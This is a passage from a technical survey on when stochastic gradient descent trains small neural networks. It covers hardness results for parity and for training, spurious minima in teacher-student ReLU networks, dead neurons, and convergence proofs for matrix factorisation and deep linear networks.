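The difficulty depends on the labels. If S is known to contain exactly three positions, only 156,849 parities remain. The network, inputs and tolerance are unchanged, but the formula now gives a lower bound of less than one query, so it rules nothing out. A fast guarantee for small networks is therefore possible in principle if it restricts the labels.

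### Precision and batch size

The gradient on a batch depends on the particular examples in the batch, so it is not quite the answer to a statistical query. Abbe and colleagues work out when this difference matters. In their version of SGD, every step draws a fresh batch of b examples, clips each coordinate of each example's gradient to [−1, 1], and rounds the average to roughly the nearest multiple of ρ.

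Suppose SGD trains a model with p parameters for T steps, using batches of size b and gradients rounded to precision ρ. If bρ² exceeds a constant times log(Tp/δ), anything SGD can learn can also be learned with statistical queries, with at most δ extra error. This is because the batch average is so close to the average over the whole distribution that rounding hides the difference. Kearns's bound therefore applies to SGD, with Tp queries and a tolerance of ρ/8.

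If bρ is below 1/8, the result reverses, and SGD on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination. The rounding is then fine enough for a gradient coordinate to give the exact number of examples in the batch that have some property. The network uses this to count the examples whose first few bits match a given pattern, and lengthens the pattern until only one example matches. The other coordinates then give that example's remaining bits. Once it has collected enough examples this way, the network runs the learning algorithm, which is built into the network.

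At precision ρ = 2⁻⁸, the imitation works for batches of fewer than 32 examples. The statistical-query limit applies only to batches larger than 65,536 times a constant and a logarithmic factor, and neither theorem covers the batch sizes in between. For gradient descent on a fixed training set of m examples, the imitation needs ρ below 1/(8m), which takes 27 bits of precision when m is 10 million.

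The imitating network is artificial and uses a special activation function made of five linear pieces, so it doesn't show that ordinary networks learn parity. But because it exists, the statistical-query argument cannot rule out a guarantee for SGD with small batches and precise arithmetic. The cryptographic argument still can, because polynomially many SGD steps are an efficient computation at any batch size.

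Parity is an obstacle in that case too if some labels are wrong. Gaussian elimination fails when a fixed share of the labels is flipped at random. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's algorithm handles such data but takes time 2^O(d/log d). According to Reyzin, it is widely believed that no efficient algorithm exists. A global minimum of a small network on enough noisy parity data would reveal the parity, so a guarantee of reaching one quickly on these datasets would contradict that belief.

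### The worst-case cost of finding the optimum

Some hardness results are about training itself rather than prediction. They concern the problem of deciding whether any parameter setting of a given architecture reaches a target loss on a given dataset. For many small networks this problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. SGD with polynomially many steps is a fast randomised algorithm, and most researchers believe that such algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems.

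The oldest results concern threshold neurons, which output only 0 or 1. Boob, Dey and Lan (2018), in *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network*, describe the earlier result that training a network with two threshold neurons in the hidden layer and one at the output is NP-complete, because the task amounts to separating points with two hyperplanes. For continuous activations, *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) attributes the first result to Jones, who showed that training a network with two sigmoid neurons feeding a linear output is NP-hard.

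Later results for ReLU networks cover different settings. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) keeps the number of neurons at one or two and lets the input dimension grow. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) keeps the input dimension at two and lets the number of neurons grow. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) adds a second output. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) studies deep networks whose weights must have a limited number of bits.

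| Source | Network | What may grow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* | one ReLU neuron | input dimension, examples | NP-hard, even to approximate the lowest squared error |
| *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* | two ReLU neurons | input dimension, examples | NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists |
| Froese and Hertrich | one hidden layer, ReLU or threshold, 2 inputs, 1 output | neurons, examples | NP-hard to decide whether a perfect fit exists |
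| Bertschinger and colleagues | one hidden layer, ReLU, 2 inputs, 2 outputs | neurons, examples | ∃ℝ-complete, even for a perfect fit |
| Doron-Arad and Mossel | deep, ReLU, weights of limited length | whole network, examples | NP-complete |
| Doron-Arad and Mossel | deep, polynomial activation of degree 2 or more, weights of limited length | whole network, examples | #P-hard, for a specially chosen loss |

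An ∃ℝ-complete problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is probably harder than anything in NP. For some of the datasets that Bertschinger and colleagues construct, every global minimum needs irrational weights, although the data are whole numbers, so no computer can store the weights digit by digit. If the number of digits is limited, as in Doron-Arad and Mossel, training ReLU networks is NP-complete. Training networks with polynomial activations remains harder, because it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. Even finding the sign of one gradient coordinate is probably intractable for these networks.

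Froese and Hertrich prove their result by translating a logic problem into a dataset. The problem is to assign true or false to variables so that exactly one of the three variables in every clause is true. To fit the data perfectly, the network's output must be zero on most of the plane and rise to 1 along a few straight ridges, each built from four ReLUs. Other data points limit each ridge to a few possible angles, and each angle represents a choice in the logic problem. A perfect fit exists exactly when the logic problem has a solution.

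When the number k of hidden neurons and the input dimension d are fixed, and the network has one output, the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the number n of examples. An algorithm by Arora and co-authors takes about 2^k n^(dk) steps, which is about 10⁶⁰³ for 10 neurons, 20 inputs and 1,000 examples. Froese and Hertrich show that, even for four ReLUs and a perfect fit, the exponent of n must grow with the dimension unless a standard hypothesis about logical satisfiability is false.

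Adding neurons can remove the difficulty. A hidden layer with at least as many neurons as examples can fit any consistent labels, so hard datasets must have more examples than neurons. Bertschinger and colleagues show that the problem stays hard even when the ratio of examples to neurons is arbitrarily large. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, show that any ReLU architecture of fixed size has a larger counterpart of the same depth that is at least as expressive and that a special-purpose algorithm can train in polynomial time. They call it a prominent open question whether the original architectures can also be trained in polynomial time. However, *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest adequate network is NP-hard for every fixed input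 dimension, even one.

These results are about worst-case datasets, whose points are carefully placed. Parity is different, because its inputs are uniformly random and almost every choice of S is hard. The NP-hardness results also concern exact optimality. Where they hold for a perfect fit, getting within a fixed multiple of the lowest loss is also NP-hard, since every multiple of zero is zero. Froese and Hertrich leave open how width and dimension affect the time needed to get within a fixed amount of the lowest loss.

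### Hard targets without bad minima

None of these results explains what stops gradient descent on a hard dataset. Small ReLU networks have spurious local minima, which are the obvious explanation. However, *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of models in which parity is just as hard but spurious local minima largely fail to explain why.

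A tree tensor network is a tree in which each node uses a table of adjustable numbers to combine the vectors it receives. The result is linear in each vector separately, as xy is linear in x and in y. If 0 is written as the vector (1, 0) and 1 as (0, 1), a 2 × 2 × 2 table can act as any two-input logic gate. A tree of d − 1 exclusive-or gates computes the parity of d bits, so a model for 64 bits needs only 504 numbers. Kearns's bound applies to this family because it can compute the parity of any subset of its inputs.

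Furman and colleagues assume squared loss averaged over all possible inputs, and a target that the model can compute exactly. They call a parameter setting minimum-norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared parameters. Their main theorem is that every minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum with zero loss, and they also checked it with the proof assistant Lean. Gradient descent in continuous time stays at minimum-norm settings if it starts at one, and weight decay pulls other runs towards such settings exponentially fast.

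The condition is necessary, because Furman and colleagues construct a three-input network with a spurious local minimum that is not at a minimum-norm setting. Even from such a point, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss increasing along the way, though it may first have to cross a long stretch of constant loss.

The proof also shows why the problem remains difficult. At a minimum-norm stationary point that is not optimal, a connected group of N nodes has unused capacity. Changing all N nodes together, each by an amount t, changes the model's output by t^N times a pattern that one can choose to reduce the error. Changing only some of them has no effect on the output. The point is therefore not a local minimum, but the loss falls only in proportion to t^N, which is tiny when t is small and N is large.

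For parity of d inputs, Furman and colleagues examine the saddle point where every table entry is ½ and the network gives both answers the value ½ on every input. Reducing the loss requires changing the root and all d/2 nodes that read the inputs, so within a small distance r the loss can drop by at most C·r^(d/2+1), where the constant C may depend on d. They call this a saddle of order at least d/2. They conjecture that the order is d − 2, and checked this numerically for 4 and 8 inputs. With 64 inputs and r = 0.1, the drop is at most C × 10⁻³³.

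A one-dimensional calculation shows how much such flatness can slow training. If the loss falls as −s^k with the distance s from the saddle, gradient descent in continuous time moves at speed ks^(k−1). Going from s = 0.1 to s = 1 takes about 1.2 units of time at a strict saddle, where k = 2, and about 10²⁸ units when k = 33.

Furman and colleagues suggest flat saddles as a likely cause of the slowness, but they do not prove that training on parity gets stuck near this saddle. Their theorem does show that spurious minima cannot be the general reason why some targets are hard to learn, since parity remains hard for gradient methods even when every minimum-norm local minimum is global. Proving that a small model has no spurious minima therefore does not prove that SGD trains it in a reasonable time.

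The PL inequality gives a time bound because it makes the excess loss shrink by a fixed fraction per step. It fails at the parity saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not minimal. More generally, suppose a small model can compute every parity and its loss is reasonably smooth. If the inequality held along every training run with a constant μ that shrank only polynomially in d, gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients would learn parity in polynomially many steps, contradicting Kearns's bound. So for some parities, either μ shrinks faster than polynomially in d or the inequality fails somewhere along the run.

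## Where training stalls in small networks

Flat saddles may make parity slow to learn. In small ReLU networks, gradient descent can also get permanently stuck above the lowest possible loss, either because it settles in a spurious local minimum or because some neurons output zero on every input. Those neurons receive no gradient, so they stay inactive.

### Spurious minima when the student matches its teacher

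Safran and Shamir (2018), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found spurious local minima in a setting that looks easy. A student network outputs the sum of K neurons, each computing max(0, w·x) with its own weight vector w. The labels come from a teacher network of the same form with M neurons, whose weight vectors are orthonormal (perpendicular to each other and of length 1). The inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is the squared error averaged over all possible inputs.

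When K = M, the student can reach zero loss by copying the teacher, but Safran and Shamir proved that spurious minima exist for every M from 6 to 20. They ran gradient descent until it stopped at a positive loss, then used a computer to bound the gradient and curvature there tightly enough to prove that a true local minimum lies nearby.

A student with K = M is underparameterised by parameter count at any width, because averaging over all inputs is equivalent to using an infinite training set.

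Huang and colleagues worked out what these minima look like. With Gaussian inputs, the loss depends on the weights only through the inner products among student neurons and between student and teacher neurons. For K = M = 17, there are 442 of these inner products, whatever the input dimension. With very small steps, gradient descent becomes a set of differential equations for the inner products, and Huang and colleagues solved these equations from 10,000 random starting points for each pair of widths.

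The final losses cluster tightly around a few values. Each value corresponds to a family of minima in which k₁ student neurons are anti-aligned, meaning they point away from the teacher neurons they should match. If neurons of the same type are interchangeable, the conditions for a stationary point with K = M reduce to 11 equations. Solving them gives a loss for each k₁, and these losses agree closely with the clusters. In simulations with 196, 392 or 784 input coordinates, where randomly drawn teacher neurons are only roughly perpendicular, the clusters are wider but remain centred on the predicted values.

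An anti-aligned student neuron, which points opposite to its teacher neuron, stays where it is because the other neurons compensate for it. Let z be the input's component along the teacher neuron's direction. The student neuron should output max(0, z), but it outputs max(0, −z), which equals max(0, z) − z, so the network's output is short by z. The other neurons can supply most of the missing z by tilting slightly towards the teacher neuron's direction, since each tilt of δ adds about δz on the half of the inputs where that neuron is active. In a rough first-order calculation, 16 other neurons that each tilt by 0.12 remove about 94% of the squared error. Five other neurons can remove only about 83%.

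The failure rates are consistent with wider networks compensating better. The table gives the share of 10,000 runs that reached the global minimum.

| Teacher neurons (M) | Student of the same width (K = M) | Student with one more neuron (K = M + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.1% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 66.4% | 97.3% |
| 15 | 21.8% | 75.4% |
| 17 | 13.2% | 57.5% |
| 19 | 7.4% | 44.2% |

These proportions agree closely with those Safran and Shamir reported. Of the runs with K = M = 17, 28% ended with one anti-aligned neuron, 29% with two, 19% with three and 8% with four.

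### What extra neurons change

A second proof, by Safran, Yehudai and Shamir in 2021, gives one reason why an extra neuron helps. Splitting a student neuron into two that together compute the same function turns a stationary point of the smaller network into one of the larger network. If the original point was a spurious minimum, the new point is a strict saddle. Huang and colleagues saw the same effect when they added an inactive neuron at a spurious minimum and slightly perturbed the weights. The network returned to the minimum when K = M and moved away when it had extra neurons.

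The larger network also has spurious minima of its own, which do not come from splitting a neuron. With K = 18 and M = 17, no run ended with exactly one anti-aligned neuron, but 2% ended with two, 11% with three and 9% with four. With K = 19, fewer than 1% of runs in total ended with two, three or four.

Huang and colleagues also compared four training methods for M = 17, again from 10,000 starting points each.

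| Training method | K = 17 | K = 18 | K = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the hidden weights | 13% | 58–64% | 78% or 99.6% |
| Gradient descent on hidden and output weights | 13% | 68% | 99.5% |
| Hidden weight vectors of fixed length | 14% | 58% | not converged |
| Hidden weight vectors kept orthonormal | not converged | not converged | not converged |

Their tables give different results for plain gradient descent with extra neurons, so two entries in the first row list more than one figure. The fixed-length result for K = 18 is not comparable with the others. A fixed-length extra neuron cannot shrink to zero, so the lowest loss is above zero, and the 58% is the share of runs that came close to the lowest loss found.

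Orthonormal weights prevent the compensation that creates the families of minima. But every run with K = M = 17 still ended at a loss between about 0.18 and 0.30, so removing these minima did not make the problem solvable.

SGD faces the same obstacles as gradient descent when every step uses a new example and the step size shrinks as the input dimension grows, because the noise then averages out and SGD follows the path of gradient descent. Larger steps add a noise term proportional to the square of the step size.

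The activation function matters too. In a few runs with K = M = 12, Huang and colleagues found anti-aligned neurons with leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, but none with the S-shaped erf function. Some networks with quadratic activations have no spurious minima.

### Students narrower than their teachers

Huang and colleagues consider only students at least as wide as their teachers. Şimşek and colleagues study narrower students, which generally cannot reach zero loss. Such a student could copy some of the teacher's neurons or use one neuron to approximate several.

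"Should Under-Parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?" studies a student network with n neurons that learns from a teacher with k > n neurons. It assumes erf activation, Gaussian inputs, trainable student output weights, and a teacher with orthonormal weight vectors and output weights of 1. Under these assumptions, it proves that "copy-average" configurations, in which each student neuron either copies one teacher neuron or averages a group of them, are stationary points. In the best such configuration, n − 1 student neurons each copy one teacher neuron, and the last averages the remaining k − n + 1.

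One can check this by working out what an average costs. Because erf is an odd function and the groups depend on independent parts of the input, the errors of different groups are uncorrelated and their costs add up. The best neuron pointing midway between m teacher neurons has an output weight of m, and its mean squared error is

m/3 − (2m²/π) arcsin(1/(2m)).

This is 0 for m = 1, which is a copy, then 0.023 for m = 2, 0.041 for m = 3 and 0.057 for m = 4. Each additional teacher neuron in a group costs less than the one before, so one large group is cheaper than several small ones. For example, a student with two neurons and a teacher with four has these options:

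- Copying one teacher neuron and averaging the other three costs 0.041.
- Averaging two pairs costs 0.046.
- Copying two teacher neurons exactly and ignoring the others costs 0.667.

The theorem compares copy-average configurations only with each other, so it does not prove that the best of them is the global minimum. In experiments with erf, gradient descent ended either at the best copy-average configuration or at a point where each student neuron approximately copied a different teacher neuron. Şimşek and colleagues found similar results for ReLU.

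### How the teacher's geometry affects success

All the teachers so far have perpendicular neurons. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, varied the directions of the teacher's neurons and trained students of the same width. Their networks have biases and output weights as well, and each student trained on 10,000 Gaussian inputs, far more than it had parameters. A run counted as successful if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. They used three kinds of teacher:

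- Maximally dissimilar teachers have weight vectors spread as far apart in direction as possible. Half of the output weights are +1 and half are −1.
- Standard teachers have normally distributed random weights and no biases.
- Minimally dissimilar teachers have all their weight vectors within 22.5 degrees of a common direction, and all their output weights are +1.

The table shows the success rates for ReLU networks with two input coordinates. Each entry comes from 1,500 runs.

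| Neurons in teacher and student | Maximally dissimilar | Standard | Minimally dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 | 50% | 27% | 8% |

With 16 neurons, only about 300 of the 1,500 runs for each kind of teacher finished, and at most 10% of those succeeded. Success rates rose with the number of input coordinates. With four neurons, going from two coordinates to eight raised the rate from 65% to 82% for maximally dissimilar teachers and from 31% to 63% for minimally dissimilar ones. Results were similar for the smooth activation functions softplus and tanh.

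Spread-out teacher neurons may be easier to learn because the student's random neurons also start out pointing in many directions, so each teacher neuron is more likely to have a student neuron nearby. Sandbrink and colleagues found that the initial overlap between student and teacher predicted success better than chance. One might still have expected similar teacher neurons to be easier, since a student could first learn what they have in common and refine the details later.

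Some failed runs ended in minima where every neuron switched on and off within the range of the data. In others, at least one neuron had gone out of bounds, so it was active on all of the data or none of it. Maximally dissimilar teachers led to fewer out-of-bounds failures than other kinds of teacher, but more failures of the first type.

In experiments with a single student neuron, the neuron went out of bounds if it started out pointing too far away from the teacher neuron. Gradient descent turned it further away and shifted its threshold past the edge of the data. Every run failed when the output weight started with the wrong sign. Training the output weights faster and the biases more slowly gives the sign time to change, and this raised success rates considerably in larger networks. Switching to Adam did not help.

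### Neurons that start out inactive

A neuron is dead if it is inactive on all of the data. Some ReLU neurons are dead before training begins, and *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) uses this to prove that SGD usually fails to reach the global minimum in a broad class of networks.

The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks of any depth with one output and squared loss. The training inputs are distinct points in a fixed d-dimensional cube, and the initial weights and biases are normally distributed. The theorem allows any step sizes and batch sizes. As the number of parameters grows, the probability that the training loss stays above its lowest possible value at every step tends to 1. This requires that the probability of the lowest possible loss being above zero also tends to 1, and that the first hidden layer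 grows without limit if other layers do.

The argument for wide networks has four steps.

1. **Some neurons start inactive.** A first-layer neuron computes max(0, w·x + c) with bias c. If a single input ranges from −1 to 1, the neuron is inactive on the whole range when c < −|w|, which has a probability of one quarter. The neurons start independently of each other, so the probability that fewer than three are inactive falls exponentially with the width. It is about 9% for 20 neurons and two in ten billion for 100.

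2. **They stay inactive.** The gradient with respect to w and c contains the slope of the ReLU, which is zero for this neuron on every input. The gradient with respect to its outgoing weights contains the neuron's output, which is also zero. No batch or step size can change these parameters. The same holds for optimizers such as Adam and SGD with momentum, because they build their updates from current and past gradients.

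3. **Three more working neurons could lower the loss.** Suppose the network makes an error on one training example. Pick a direction in which this example's position differs from that of every other example. Shift and scale the position t so that this example is at t = 0 and all the others are more than 1 away. The function

   2 max(0, t + ½) + 10 max(0, t − 1) − 12 max(0, t − ¾)

   equals 1 at t = 0 and zero wherever t is below −1 or above 1. Three neurons can therefore correct the prediction for one example without affecting any other.

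4. **The run misses the optimum.** With high probability, at least three first-layer neurons are inactive throughout training. The network therefore never does better than the best network with three inactive neurons, and that network's loss is strictly above the global minimum.

In a network with one hidden layer, the bump adds directly to the output, but in deeper networks it has to pass through the later layers. Do and colleagues show that the three neurons can then move one prediction to any value strictly between two of the network's predictions while leaving the rest unchanged. They need further arguments for cases where this is not enough.

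The probability that a neuron is inactive on the whole cube falls quickly with the number of inputs. If every coordinate ranges from −1 to 1 and all weights and biases have the same variance, it is 25% for one input, 11% for two and less than one in 100,000 for ten. With ten inputs, a first layer therefore needs hundreds of thousands of neurons for the expected number of inactive ones to reach three. The theorem describes a limit, and in high dimensions a network may have to be very large to approach it. The proof also relies on random biases. If all biases start at zero and the cube extends to both sides of zero in every coordinate, no neuron is inactive on the whole cube.

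### Why the minimum loss must be above zero

For one hidden layer, the bump also gives a lower bound on the gap between the final loss and the global minimum. Suppose training ends with three inactive neurons and a mean squared error of L on n examples. At least one example has a squared error of L or more, so using the three neurons to correct it with a bump lowers the loss by at least L/n. The global minimum loss L* is therefore at most L − L/n. Since L is at least L*, the final loss is at least L*/n above the global minimum.

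If L* is zero, this bound is zero and the argument proves nothing, because the other neurons may already fit every example without the three inactive ones. The theorem therefore does not contradict the convergence proofs for wide networks, since a wide enough network can interpolate a fixed number of examples, which makes L* zero. For L* to stay above zero as the network grows, the training set must grow with it, so that the network never fits all the labels.

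Any network to which the condition applies is underparameterised, because it cannot fit the labels in its training set. The condition does not apply to every underparameterised network, though, since a student with K = M can be underparameterised by parameter count and yet fit its teacher's labels exactly. Dead neurons can still stall such a student's training, as they did in Sandbrink and colleagues' experiments, but this theorem does not cover that case.

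The gap to the minimum loss may be small. With L* = 0.1 and a million examples, the bound guarantees a gap of only 0.0000001. Do and colleagues stress that their result does not mean SGD fails to train neural networks. SGD may still reach a loss close to the minimum, but any explanation of its success would then have to rely on nearly optimal losses rather than convergence to the global minimum.

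In a network with one hidden layer, dead neurons make the network narrower. With one input between −1 and 1, a layer of 1,000 neurons starts with about 250 dead ones, so it trains like a layer of 750. Failing to reach the optimum for 1,000 neurons matters little if 750 neurons can do almost as well. The theorem does not establish whether SGD reaches even the narrower network's optimum.

### A follow-up without that condition

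The condition on the minimum loss is hard to check for a given problem. In a March 2025 follow-up, *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Do, Jentzen and Riekert replace it with a condition on the data, that the best possible prediction must depend on the input. Their theorems concern the loss averaged over the whole data distribution, not just the training set. They also allow other activation functions that are constant over some interval.

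The proof uses a more severe failure than three dead neurons, in which every neuron in a hidden layer is inactive. The network then gives the same output for every input, and no gradient reaches that layer or the ones before it. The later layers can still change this constant output, but the network cannot reach the optimal loss unless a constant is the best prediction. In that case, an earlier theorem shows that SGD reaches the optimal loss with probability one.

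Any fixed network with at least one hidden layer has a positive probability of starting with an entire layer inactive, so SGD has a positive probability of missing the optimal loss. The theorem gives no estimate of this probability. For a single hidden layer of 20 ReLU neurons and one input between −1 and 1, the probability that all 20 neurons start inactive is (1/4)²⁰, or about one in a trillion.

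A second theorem in the follow-up shows that the probability of missing the optimum tends to 1 as depth grows. A layer of width l has about l(l + 1) parameters, and if each falls in a suitable range with probability p, the whole layer is inactive with probability p^(l(l+1)). Each added layer is another chance for this to happen, but the depth needed grows extremely fast with width. If p = 1/4, for example, the first inactive layer would appear on average after about 4,000 layers of width 2, or about 10⁶⁶ layers of width 10.

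## Small non-convex models that SGD provably solves

Spurious minima and dead neurons stall small ReLU networks, but some small non-convex models have neither. For several of these models, gradient training provably converges to the global minimum, even when the lowest possible loss is above zero. The proofs rely on the particular shape of each loss surface, so they do not require the model to have extra parameters.

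### Two parameters that cannot fit three numbers

Let A be the 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The model has two parameters, w = (w₁, w₂), and approximates A by the matrix wwᵀ, whose entries are w₁², w₁w₂ and w₂². The loss is

L(w) = ¼‖A − wwᵀ‖²,

a quarter of the sum of the squared errors in the four entries. A perfect fit would need w₁² = 2, w₂² = 1 and w₁w₂ = 0, which is impossible. By parameter count the model is underparameterised, with two parameters for three distinct numbers.

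The gradient is ‖w‖²w − Aw. It vanishes when w = 0, or when w is an eigenvector of A whose squared length equals its eigenvalue. The Hessian is 2wwᵀ + ‖w‖²I − A, which is diagonal at every stationary point.

| Stationary point | Loss | Diagonal of the Hessian | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.25 | −2, −1 | local maximum |
| (0, ±1) | 1.00 | −1, 2 | strict saddle |
| (±√2, 0) | 0.25 | 4, 1 | global minimum |

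The surface is not convex, because the point halfway between the two global minima is the local maximum. The PL inequality fails at (0, 1), where the gradient is zero and the loss is 0.75 above its minimum. But every local minimum is global, and only runs that start with w₁ exactly zero can converge to a saddle.

In continuous time, w₁ changes at the rate (2 − ‖w‖²)w₁ and w₂ at the rate (1 − ‖w‖²)w₂. The ratio w₁/w₂ therefore grows as eᵗ, whatever the length of w. After 10 units of time the ratio has grown by a factor of about 22,000, and w points almost exactly along the first axis. Its length then settles at √2.

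To train the same model with SGD, take two data points, x = (√2, 1) and x = (√2, −1). The average of xxᵀ over the two is A. If the loss on one example is ¼‖xxᵀ − wwᵀ‖², the average loss is L(w) + 1, which has the same gradient and the same stationary points. One SGD step is

w ← w − α(‖w‖²w − (x·w)x).

If SGD starts exactly on the saddle at (0, 1) with α = 0.1, this step moves it to (0.14, 1) or (−0.14, 1), depending on the example. Full-batch gradient descent would stay at the saddle. Here the batch noise happens to point along the direction in which the loss falls, and the average gradient then makes w₁ ten times as large as w₂ within about 40 steps.

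At the global minimum the two examples' gradients are (0, −2) and (0, 2), so SGD keeps fluctuating if the step size α is fixed. Linearising the update around the minimum gives an average excess loss of about α. With a step size of 1/t at step t, the excess loss near the minimum shrinks as 2/t, which is 0.0002 after 10,000 steps.

### Principal component analysis and low-rank factorisation

The example is a small case of principal component analysis, which looks for the direction in which a dataset varies most. With d coordinates, A is a d × d matrix with up to d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, and w has d parameters. At d = 100, w has 100 parameters to fit up to 5,050 distinct entries of A.

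Ma (2021), in *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?*, proves that every local minimum of this loss is global, for any symmetric A without negative eigenvalues. Suppose w is a stationary point with eigenvalue λ smaller than the largest eigenvalue λ₁. Along the top eigenvector, the loss has curvature λ − λ₁, which is negative, so w is not a local minimum. The same argument covers w = 0, where the curvature is −λ₁.

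The gap between eigenvalues determines how quickly the component along the top eigenvector dominates. In continuous time, the ratio of this component to one with eigenvalue λ grows by a factor of e^((λ₁ − λ)t), so separating the two takes 100 times as long if the gap is 0.01 instead of 1. When the gap is small, the loss at the wrong eigenvector is also close to the minimum, exceeding it by only ¼(λ₁² − λ²).

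To turn such a picture into a theorem about SGD, one must also control the points near the stationary points. Ma's condition is that any point with a small gradient and no strongly negative curvature must lie close to a global minimum. SGD then gets within any chosen distance of a global minimum in a number of steps polynomial in the dimension and in the inverses of that distance and of the curvature threshold. The curvature requirement is essential, and the parity saddles of tree tensor networks violate it because the loss around them falls too slowly to produce negative second derivatives.

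For matrices of rank r one can write the constants down. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017) treats the problem of recovering a rank-r matrix as UUᵀ, where U has r columns and the optimal loss is zero. Let σ be the r-th largest singular value of the target. Every point then satisfies at least one of three conditions:

- the gradient has length at least σ^(3/2)/24;
- the loss curves downward in some direction with curvature −σ/3 or lower;
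- a global minimum lies within √σ/3.

The algorithm in that paper is gradient descent with small random perturbations, not SGD.

Plain SGD can also diverge on these losses. The gradient grows with the cube of w, so no step size is small enough for every starting point. In the two-parameter example with α = 0.1, gradient descent from (5, 0) goes to (−6.5, 0), then to (19.7, 0), and then diverges. De Sa, Olukotun and Ré (2014), in *Global Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Some Non-convex Matrix Problems*, show that standard SGD on a low-rank factorisation always has such starting points. They modify the algorithm to resemble power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix until it lines up with the top eigenvector. For this version they prove a rate of convergence to the global optimum from a random start.

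### Deep linear networks with a bottleneck

A deep linear network multiplies its input by N weight matrices in turn, with no activation function between them. It can compute only linear functions, but its loss is not convex in the weights. If one hidden layer has only r neurons, the product of the matrices has rank at most r, so the network may be unable to fit even data that a linear function fits exactly. The two-parameter model is the case with two layers and r = 1, in which the matrices are w and its transpose.

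*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, a survey by Wendin and Altafini (2025), reports that every local minimum of a deep linear network is global under squared loss. For other convex losses, the theorem also assumes that the network has no bottlenecks. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent in continuous time, always converges to a stationary point. In networks with one hidden layer it almost always avoids strict saddles, but Wendin and Altafini warn that this may not hold for non-strict saddles. When the initial weights are small, the network learns the singular values of the input-output relation one at a time, from largest to smallest, and the loss stays almost flat in between.

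Linear networks with three or more layers have some saddles that are not strict. In the simplest example, the network multiplies N scalar weights to fit the label 1, with loss ½(1 − w₁w₂…w_N)². If all N weights equal s, the loss near s = 0 is ½ − s^N, up to smaller terms. For N = 2 the curvature along this line is negative at the origin, but for N = 3 the Hessian there is zero. Gradient flow takes about 4 units of time to go from s = 0.01 to s = 0.5 with two layers, and about 98 with three. A theorem that assumes strict saddles therefore does not cover deep linear networks in general.

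Until recently the results for these networks concerned gradient flow and full-batch gradient descent. In October 2026 Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, proved an almost-sure convergence result for SGD with batches of any size. They add to the squared loss a penalty

λ(½‖W‖²)^β, with β ≥ N,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of all squared weights. If β = N, λ must also exceed a certain threshold. The step size must shrink, but slowly enough that the steps still add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. With probability one, the loss then converges, the gradient tends to zero, and the distance from the weights to the set of stationary points tends to zero.

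The penalty stops SGD from diverging. For large weights, the squared loss of an N-layer network can grow as the 2N-th power of their size, while the penalty grows as the 2β-th power, so with β ≥ N it can keep the weights bounded. Ordinary weight decay corresponds to β = 1, which the theorem excludes because N is at least 2. Nguegnang and colleagues describe the case without a penalty as still open because they could not show that the weights stay bounded.

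Their theorem holds for every starting point, but it does not guarantee a global minimum, since the set of stationary points includes the saddles. If all the weights start at zero, every batch gradient and the penalty's gradient are zero, so SGD never moves. A theorem about global minima would have to restrict the starting point and show that the noise, or the random start, keeps SGD away from the saddles, including those that are not strict.

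The step sizes the theorem permits can be very small. In one experiment the network has layers of 70, 5, 38 and 70 neurons, so it has 3,200 weights for 300 examples with 70 outputs each. With the reported constants, the formula for fixed schedules gives a first step of at most 0.00003. A second schedule, which adapts to the current size of the weights, allows a first step of about 1 and converged faster in the experiments. The targets came from a network of the same shape, so without the penalty the lowest loss would be zero.

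*Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (2025) reports that Lugosi and Nualart proved in 2024 that SGD dynamics on deep linear networks converge to the global optimum under regularity assumptions on the loss surface.

### One neuron with noisy labels

A single neuron with an S-shaped activation σ has a non-convex squared loss. Ma treats the case where the labels come from a neuron of the same kind, y = σ(w*·x) + ε, with an unknown weight vector w* and random noise ε of mean zero. His assumptions are that

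- the inputs have length at most B and vary in every direction;
- w* has length at most R;
- σ is known, takes values between 0 and 1, and has a slope between γ > 0 and 1 wherever |w·x| ≤ BR;
- the noise never exceeds 1 in size.

Because of the noise, the lowest loss is above zero.

The proof looks at the gradient's component along w − w*, the direction away from the solution. With L the loss ½(σ(w·x) − y)² averaged over all inputs,

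∇L(w)·(w − w*) = E[(σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x)) σ′(w·x) (w·x − w*·x)].

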